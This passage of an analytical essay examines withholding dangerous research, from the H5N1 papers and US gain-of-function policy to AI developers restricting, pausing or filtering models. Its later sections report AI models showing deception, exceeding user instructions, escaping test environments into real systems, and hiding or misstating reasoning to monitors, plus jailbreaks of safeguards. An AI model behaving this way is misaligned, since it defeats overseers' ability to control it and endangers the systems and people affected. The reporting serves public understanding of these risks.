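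Export laws meant to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading made the problem worse, because they made it harder to publish a paper with parts left out and share those parts privately than to publish it in full. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) lists American and Dutch restrictions on exporting sensitive information among the obstacles. American rules largely exempt openly published research, so an uncut paper could go to the whole world, while sending the missing pages privately to one foreign flu laboratory might have required a licence.

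A third explanation, only partly convincing, is that the information had already spread. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference, and reviewers, editors, officials and board members had read the manuscripts. Holtcamp points out that controlling a manuscript's spread is virtually impossible once it exists. However, a critic of the research contends in Biosafety Now's *Chilled Virology* that only a handful of people had seen the papers when the argument began. Both can be true. By December 2011 anyone interested knew that the experiments had worked, so it was too late to contain the idea hazard. There is much less evidence that the full methods, which the board wanted to protect, had spread widely.

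The argument also created an attention hazard, because few people outside virology would have read either paper if the government hadn't asked for cuts.

### Were they right to publish?

The majority and the minority on the board disagreed first about a fact. The majority thought the viruses described in the papers did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be both, and that his paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse it. Eighteen experts had read the same manuscript and discussed it with its author, and they still could not agree on this. Their disagreement is a reason to doubt that a committee can reliably sort dangerous papers from safe ones.

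They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority argued that laboratories could watch for the changes the papers identified, and so recognise a threatening strain in birds, pigs or people sooner and choose better vaccine stocks. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, in which case looking for the laboratory's version would be a distraction. They added that the existing surveillance network was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. The majority conceded that more research was needed to confirm the benefits it hoped for.

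Withholding results also risked damaging international cooperation. Countries where H5N1 circulates supply the virus samples that everyone else studies, and in 2011 WHO's members had agreed on a framework for sharing both the samples and the benefits. If those countries had learned that the US government had cut the results, they might have become less willing to send samples. The NSABB's majority took this risk seriously. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, noted that WHO's interest in protecting the agreement and the large number of scientists in the room would both have pushed the Geneva group towards openness.

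Lewis and colleagues count nature among the bad actors in this dilemma. Publishing helps people who would deliberately misuse the research, but withholding it "aids" the natural virus by hiding information needed to track it. Redaction would mainly have delayed the less skilled of the deliberate misusers. Kawaoka and Fouchier reached the same general conclusion in the same year through different experiments, which suggests that another expert group could soon have reached it without their papers.

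Nobody is publicly known to have misused either paper since 2012, but that is weak evidence for the majority because serious attempts are rare and mostly secret. A better defence of the decision to publish is that the alternatives were poor. The journals could have held the papers until a system for sharing the details existed, but the policy the US government issued in July 2026 still didn't include one, so waiting would have kept the details from flu researchers for at least fourteen years. NIH's earlier decision deserves more criticism, because the agency funded both studies without asking what anyone would do with the results if the experiments succeeded. The same gap reappeared with the horsepox paper.

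### The botulinum sequence

The next case was the botulinum toxin reported in 2013. This time the scientists themselves asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish their two papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed on the grounds that no antitoxin existed yet.

This arrangement avoided some of the problems of the H5N1 affair. The researchers acted before publication, held back one clearly defined item, and needed no government approval. But they kept it secret because there seemed to be no antitoxin, and the secrecy probably delayed the discovery that an existing one worked. The laboratories that eventually tested the organism also found the toxin less novel than the first papers had suggested. The sequence later became public.

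Keim, who in Geneva had declined to support full publication of the H5N1 papers, wrote the commentary on the reassessment. He accepted that scientists should identify and reduce the dangers of such work, but called it "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". When only one laboratory has a sequence, no competitor can work on it, so outsiders cannot easily tell an honest decision to withhold it for safety from a self-interested one.

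The stakes were also lower than with flu. Lewis and colleagues think the worst outcome would have been a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, since even state weapons programmes have struggled to spread toxins widely. They conclude that at least limited disclosure would probably have been better, which seems right. If the researchers who reported the toxin had given its sequence to a few independent laboratories at the start, they could have tested existing antitoxins against the toxin much sooner, without helping an attacker.

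### Tiered access through IBBIS

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper under the kind of arrangement it had asked for in 2011. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues examined how well the companies that make DNA to order can recognise dangerous proteins that AI has redesigned. The paper gives the main findings, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code.

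IBBIS keeps the material in tiers by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft, where Wittmann and Horvitz work, gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for looking after the material. IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the information stops being dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

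The main difference from 2012 is that the authors and the journal had all this in place before publication, so nobody had to create an institution in a few weeks under press attention. Because a private body runs the scheme, it does not depend on governments agreeing who may read what, although export law still applies to anything the body sends abroad.

This is an easier case than H5N1, though. The people with the best reason to ask for the data are DNA suppliers and screening researchers, a fairly small professional group. Flu surveillance involves public laboratories all over the world, and a health ministry would probably complain loudly if a private committee in another country turned it down. The scheme also relies on researchers agreeing to hand over their material. A team that wanted to publish everything could still do so, which is the unilateralist's curse again.

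### From cutting papers to refusing money

American officials drew a different lesson from 2012, that they should step in before the experiment. On 29 March, the day the NSABB met to reconsider the two papers, the government issued a policy for reviewing dual-use research when scientists apply for funding. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, judges that the policy would have caught both H5N1 studies. The government has since rewritten its rules several times, changing both its conditions for funding and its expectations about the results.

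| Policy | Risky proposals | Their results |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, dual-use research | Agencies review work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Agencies may ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or refuse to fund it |
| 2013, H5N1 | The health department reviews them against seven criteria | Researchers should expect to share them broadly |
| 2014, funding pause | No new money for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS | No new rule |
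| 2017, enhanced pandemic pathogens | Funding can resume after review by the department | Researchers should communicate them "responsibly" |
| 2024, combined policy | Review covers more kinds of work | As in 2017 |
| 2026, high-risk research | No federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research | Journals should consider special review |

Under the 2013 criteria, the government would fund such work only if it expected scientists to share the results broadly, so nobody would have to redact a finished paper. The 2017 version dropped this condition because, Epstein explains, its drafters recognised that broad sharing might sometimes make misuse more likely. The change was more realistic, but it brought back the possibility of a result too dangerous to publish, and the new version included no system for handling one.

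The 2014 pause had a different cause, a series of accidents at American government laboratories. That year they shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and found the forgotten smallpox vials. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to trust that even the best laboratories could contain an engineered virus. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017, when it adopted its new review process.

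Only four proposals went through that process in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of the third and rejected the fourth. Yet when researchers surveyed biosafety staff, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said that their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was not being reviewed, and Epstein finds neither reassuring.

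The 2024 policy covered more research, but it dropped what Epstein considers the most important of the earlier principles, that nobody should build a pathogen that could credibly cause a pandemic only if a laboratory made it first. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order told agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared for the rules that the order displaced. The order allowed 120 days for a replacement, but it took more than fourteen months.

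### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that could significantly harm society and that aims to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and widening the range of hosts it can infect, so the policy would almost certainly rule out both H5N1 studies. Work that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead if a new independent review body finds it falls outside the ban.

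The policy does not address destroying altered pathogens that laboratories already hold, or require anyone to list them. Researchers doing borderline work need a plan for reducing the risks, which can include limits on physical access to laboratories and materials. Older federal rules on possessing, using and transferring listed pathogens and toxins also still apply. So by default, laboratories keep existing material secured, although nobody seems to have decided this case by case.

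Under the ban, funded researchers who find that their work may have accidentally become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The policy does not tell them what to do with the sample. The stories about scientists quietly discarding virus stocks after the mousepox result show why an instruction would be useful. A frightened researcher might destroy the sample before reporting it, which would remove a danger but also the best evidence of what the danger was.

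The policy also indirectly makes destroying a stock more final for federally funded American laboratories. One of the seven outcomes is recreating an eradicated or extinct pathogen, so these laboratories can no longer count on recreating a pathogen after destroying their stock, the fallback Pirbright had for rinderpest.

The policy's provisions on publication are mostly suggestions for journals, editors and institutions. If a journal asks authors to flag such research, the authors must describe the precautions they took and any limits on information that came with their funding. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Institutions should avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. None of this provides a way to share the withheld part of a paper, although the NSABB urged the government in 2012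 to develop one "expeditiously".

Journals may not be ready for even this much. Holtcamp described a survey in which only 7.7 per cent of 155 life-science journals had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. More may have one now, but an author rejected by a careful journal can still try a less careful one. The ban on federal funding does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Work on designs that exist only as data, such as those behind the IBBIS arrangement, can therefore still receive federal money, and the policy largely leaves researchers and their funders to decide how to handle the designs.

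### The dispute over preparedness

The American Society for Microbiology objected within days that the policy defines the forbidden work too broadly and that stopping it "will impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a Californian hospital, said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding completely "undermines our primary defense". Some scientists who want tighter regulation also fear that vague wording will confuse researchers about what the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

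The government responds that some research is too dangerous for any likely benefit to justify, and that the policy does not restrict useful work. It does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or of countermeasures against biological weapons. The review body can also decide within 30 days if a project is critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared emergency.

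This answer is adequate for most vaccine and drug research, which does not involve any of the seven outcomes. It is weaker for the projects in dispute. For example, to find out whether a virus could escape a new drug, researchers may have to see whether the virus becomes resistant, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh any contribution to countermeasures against the possible harm. Whether such a project is forbidden or merely needs review will therefore depend on the judgement of individual officials, and a cautious university may drop it rather than find out. Its staff can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report dangerous work.

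The critics' case also has a weak point, because four reviews in seven years suggest that existing safeguards left a gap. Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, told Infection Control Today that those safeguards already support safe science and asked what gap a new committee would fill. A narrower ban with clearer examples would probably have filled the gap with less disruption to research on ordinary diseases.

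For now, scientists can't tell how narrow the ban will be in practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept all flagged projects on hold until the agency issued its own instructions. The policy gives agencies 120 days to do this in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Extending the ban to work without federal funding would take a new law, and no American law can stop a foreign government from funding the same experiment in its own laboratories.

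## What happens when an AI developer holds a model back?

The plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed partly because nobody could show the missing pages to some scientists and still control where the pages went next. AI companies can keep more control by storing a model's weights on their own computers and letting chosen customers use the model over the internet. Customers see the answers without holding a copy. The companies already have the accounts and logs this requires, and they can cut a customer off later. This makes a model much easier to withhold in part than a paper, and also easier for a government to take away, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

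### GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word, it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, gave "malicious applications" as the reason for publishing only a version about a twelfth of the size. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

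OpenAI called this staged release. Nobody could recall a version once its weights were public, but each version was only somewhat more capable than the last, and OpenAI and its research partners had months between releases to look for misuse.

In August 2019, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released its full-size model, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version. Their copy took about $50,000 worth of computing. Because others could readily make a substitute, withholding the model kept it from a determined user for about six months.

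When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. The model was probably never very dangerous, since the Brown copy had been freely available for weeks and OpenAI still found little abuse. Supporters of staged release can say instead that the caution worked, but that seems less likely.

Some researchers thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making the results harder for other scientists to reproduce. Critics made a similar charge in 2026 against Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written the GPT-2 paper.

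### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it was unusually good at finding software flaws and building exploits, which are attacks that use those flaws. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser that have since been fixed, its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

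Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, lists Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic offered $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse.

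A head start of this kind can have lasting benefits. Once a company fixes a flaw and its users install the fix, an attacker with an equally capable model can no longer exploit it. Withholding details of a virus doesn't offer the same protection, because flu researchers cannot make the human population immune in a few months.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

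Those 10,000 flaws had been found, but not necessarily fixed. Anthropic acknowledged that the slow part of the work was now verifying, reporting and fixing them. The scheme's benefit therefore depends on how many have been fixed, which the company did not say. Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is fixed, and a partner's list of unfixed flaws is worth stealing.

The scheme was also small for its purpose. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had invited or admitted only about 200. Some people also gained access to Mythos Preview without authorisation. But Anthropic at least chose the users and managed their access itself, which no agency would do for readers of the H5N1 papers.

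### How much was there to hold back?

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how two groups challenged the idea that Mythos Preview was special within weeks. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, took code from the examples Anthropic had published and gave it to eight other models, some of them small and open to anyone. All eight found the flaw in one showcase example, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies price usage). Results on a second example were uneven. Vidoc Security ran publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the second example. The Anthropic model found the flaw in all three runs and the OpenAI model in none.

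Fort's result is weaker than it looks, because the models received the relevant piece of code, whereas somebody hunting for flaws has to work out where to look in a huge program. Fort also gave the models the repaired version. Three of them labelled it unsafe in every run and gave made-up reasons, and only one clearly identified the repair. A model that labels all code unsafe will also catch every real flaw. Fort concluded that the most important part is the system around a model, which picks targets and separates real flaws from false alarms. Both groups left open the possibility that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits.

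Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, which resolves much of the disagreement. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests), most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some had called its equal, was about three months ahead. Part of the confusion came from tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one the partners received.

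Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mozilla rated the model as highly as an elite security researcher, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it. According to Willison, volunteers who maintain such software had noticed a flood of good AI-written reports before Mythos Preview was announced, which also suggests that finding flaws with AI was already fairly common.

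An attacker has to both find software flaws and build exploits for them, so it still made sense to withhold a model that was far ahead only in building exploits. The restriction mainly limited access to that ability. It did not keep the world's software flaws secret, although some of Anthropic's publicity encouraged people to believe it did.

Critics also suspected the company's motives. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Willison admitted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but judged the caution warranted. These explanations could all be true, and a company short of computing capacity loses little by being cautious. But lack of capacity alone would not explain why Anthropic released a model of the same class to the general public in June and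 still kept the less restricted one for approved partners.

That public model was Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June after a wait of about two months. It had safeguards meant to block dangerous uses, especially in cybersecurity. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a related model, Mythos 5, went only to Glasswing partners. A week before Fable's release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. But Anthropic later said that testers had already been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks by then. Either the warning was out of date when Anthropic published it, or the company released Fable with weaker safeguards than it had said were needed.

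### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* explains that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

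The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration that revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

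Anthropic's broader defence was that no company can prevent every jailbreak. Fable's safeguards were supposed to make each one either narrow or very difficult to find, and Anthropic watched for successful attacks so that it could shut them down. To help with this, it stored customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked. Before launch, outside testers, including the US and British governments, had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release any.

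That argument is somewhat persuasive, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its own. Amodei was also in an awkward position because, two days before the order, he had called for the release of unsafe models to be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic replied that it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, and that this order met none of those standards.

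Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The Dutch government had also used export law when it wanted some control over Fouchier's bird flu paper. Export controls can still restrict access to a hosted model after its release, whereas they can do nothing about a paper once a journal has printed it.

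In late June the government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, though Axios found it unclear what the company had changed to satisfy the officials. One visible change was that Fable 5 would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm.

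The episode is the clearest demonstration so far that a developer can withdraw a hosted model. By Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and the company cut them all off within hours. Nobody could have done this with an open-weight model. But the withdrawal did not undo what users had already done with Fable 5. Any exploit somebody had built with it in those three days would still work afterwards.

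It also shows that developers don't decide alone who can use their models. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also took the models away from Americans and from defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair their software. Officials then chose which organisations got Mythos 5 back first. The same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. A government that can have a model switched off in an evening, without giving its reasons, can probably also insist on keeping one running for its own use, so a company may be unable to keep its promise to lock a dangerous model away.

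### A model held back for its own behaviour

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about what the model itself might do. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back.

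OpenAI based its decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra on a comparison with the model it had just released. Astra did worse than that model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it reported truthfully what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Observers had expected Astra to improve mainly at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Such faults do the most damage in those tasks, because nobody is watching each step.

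The decision was unusual because OpenAI had a finished product and a launch month. But the company probably lost less than it might seem. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI did not throw away its work on the new model. It planned to use the same base model (the underlying model before its final training) for further research, according to Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the Wall Street Journal's report.

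Withholding a model from customers removes only part of the danger if the model deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, because it can also do so inside the company for as long as staff keep running it. Withholding works better when the danger is misuse by hackers, provided they can't reach the model. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe both inside the company and with users. The need for this had become clear that summer, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal test environments and in some cases broke into real systems in pursuit of a goal, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

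### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Amodei revealed several separate restrictions in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Each keeps a model from different people, but much of the press coverage merged them into a single six-week release delay.

| Measure | Who goes without | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | The public | Until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improve |
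| Limited internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic's staff, in part | While testing continued and controls were strengthened |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Everyone, since the model does not exist yet | At least six weeks, to January |
| Waiting period for each new frontier model | Anthropic's own research on more capable models | 14 days after training |

Misuse classifiers are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic had found that its own classifiers were not good enough for more capable models, so it had already delayed some launches. The release pause has no end date. It lasts until Anthropic meets a condition, and Anthropic alone judges whether it has. The resolution on smallpox research had the same weakness. The smallpox laboratories had reasons to keep their work going, whereas a company that earns nothing from an unreleased model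 has a strong reason to declare the condition met. The more likely failure here is therefore that the pause ends too early.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) makes clear that the pause did not affect products already on sale. Anthropic was in effect declining to add to what it had released, and did not suggest withdrawing any of it.

The delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, postponed the creation of the model itself. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to guard its weights better and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely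 more than a few months apart.

In terms of safety it may be much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thought this estimate slightly too low. The 14-day waiting period attracted less attention but should matter more. According to Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but the ranking makes sense because a waiting period, unlike a late start on one training run, stops a company from immediately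 using its best model to build a better one.

Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks when it announced the pause, and its shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened afterwards, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's share price is weak evidence that the company was seeking publicity, and Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, which is costly if it lasts.

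Publicity is part of Amodei's stated plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic tries to pressure rivals to adopt responsible practices by showing that those practices are possible. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. A secret pause could not work this way. A better test of the pause is therefore whether competitors follow, and by early December it was too soon to tell. Many of the company's critics were unimpressed. Days before the stock market listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

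### Keeping the strongest models inside for good

A pause implies that the company will eventually release the model. On 24 November Axios published Mills's report on employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who doubted that releasing the strongest models would ever be safe. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. This led to the proposal to use such models only inside the companies and sell outsiders narrower products.

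Holding a model back has some advantages. A few thousand employees are easier to watch than a billion users, and an attacker has to break in rather than open an account. The company can also decide later what to do with the model, which has quasi-option value if it expects to learn how to control the model better. Some of the insiders Mills spoke to think the control problem is fixable, but others are unconvinced.

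But an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

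Internal use also concentrates power. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a related complaint from critics, who say that slowing AI development could entrench the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. The complaint applies more strongly to models that a company withholds but keeps using, because a real freeze would stop the leaders too. A company with an internal-only model gives up sales but can still use the model, including to help design the next one. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years. Nobody outside the company could have used that model on their own problems. Amodei's waiting period would slightly reduce this advantage by briefly keeping each new frontier model out of the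 company's own research on more capable ones.

The risk also becomes harder for outsiders to see. People could argue about Mythos Preview because some had used it. The curl maintainers published their disappointing result, Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and Epoch AI could combine these findings to correct both the hype and the backlash. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely to itself, the public would have had only the company's word for how dangerous it was and how well it was being controlled. Employees would know more, but several told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

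Anthropic has responded by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. This reduces the secrecy but not the power. The access is also voluntary, so the company can presumably end it. Amodei proposes making it compulsory for all frontier companies, along with risk assessments before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. He also wants the government to be able to block both internal deployments and releases, under a defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That phrase describes the June order well.

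Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. He is probably right, and experts might split over AI models as the NSABB did over the bird flu papers. Some outside check still seems necessary if a company is going to keep its strongest models internal for years. A company can reasonably ask for some trust when it holds a model back for two months to finish testing, but it is asking for much more if it intends to be the model's only user indefinitely.

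### Taking the danger out before release

All of these restrictions leave the dangerous ability in the model and control who can use it. Such controls do not work for an open-weight model, so a developer that intends to publish the weights can filter the training data instead, as OpenAI did in 2025. This resembles redacting a paper, except that the developer removes the material before training the model.

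Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to reduce its hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which was still well above the previous Kimi model's 33 per cent.

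The new model gained 48 points on its predecessor with the filtering and would have gained 57.5 without it, so Moonshot removed about a sixth of the improvement. That reduction is worthwhile if it cost the company little, and few developers publish figures showing that their own precautions had such a modest effect. But the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been far more useful for hacking than the unfiltered model before it.

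Hacking ability may be especially hard to filter out. Much of it is ordinary programming skill used for harm, and a model that has learned to write and repair complicated software has also learned a lot about how software breaks. Moonshot could hardly have removed that knowledge without ruining the product. Knowledge of particular pathogens is probably easier to remove, because most uses of a model don't require it.

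Filtering also has to be right the first time. Anthropic could change how Fable 5 handled coding tasks after the June order, and every user got the new version. Moonshot made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro public on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Moonshot could apply a better filter to its next model, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep the hacking ability they came with.

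## How long before others have the same thing?

Anyone with enough computing hardware can now run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and neither Anthropic nor the US government has any control over that. Withholding a model does not stop another company from publishing a similar one, and someone else can still work out a design that has been destroyed. In most cases, withholding or destroying research only delays others. How useful the delay is depends on how long it lasts and who has to wait, since a government and a lone criminal have very different ways of getting a substitute.

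The wait should be longest when a capability depends on skills that nobody can copy from a file. Nuclear weapons are the best-studied example.

### Can the world forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disputed the common view that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They accepted that textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but argued that designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, that knowledge would be lost when they died. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to go through something like the original invention again, even with the old documents. The weapons would then have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense".

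Their evidence comes from history and from interviews with weapons designers, and they summarised it for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

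In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American atomic bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. They were among the best physicists in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, yet they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also tried to copy the American bomb, with help from several scientists who had worked on it. It too took longer than the Manhattan Project, and its bomb differed significantly from the original. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed, but its staff still had to learn to operate it, and they had not finished a bomb by the time Iraq was defeated in 1991.

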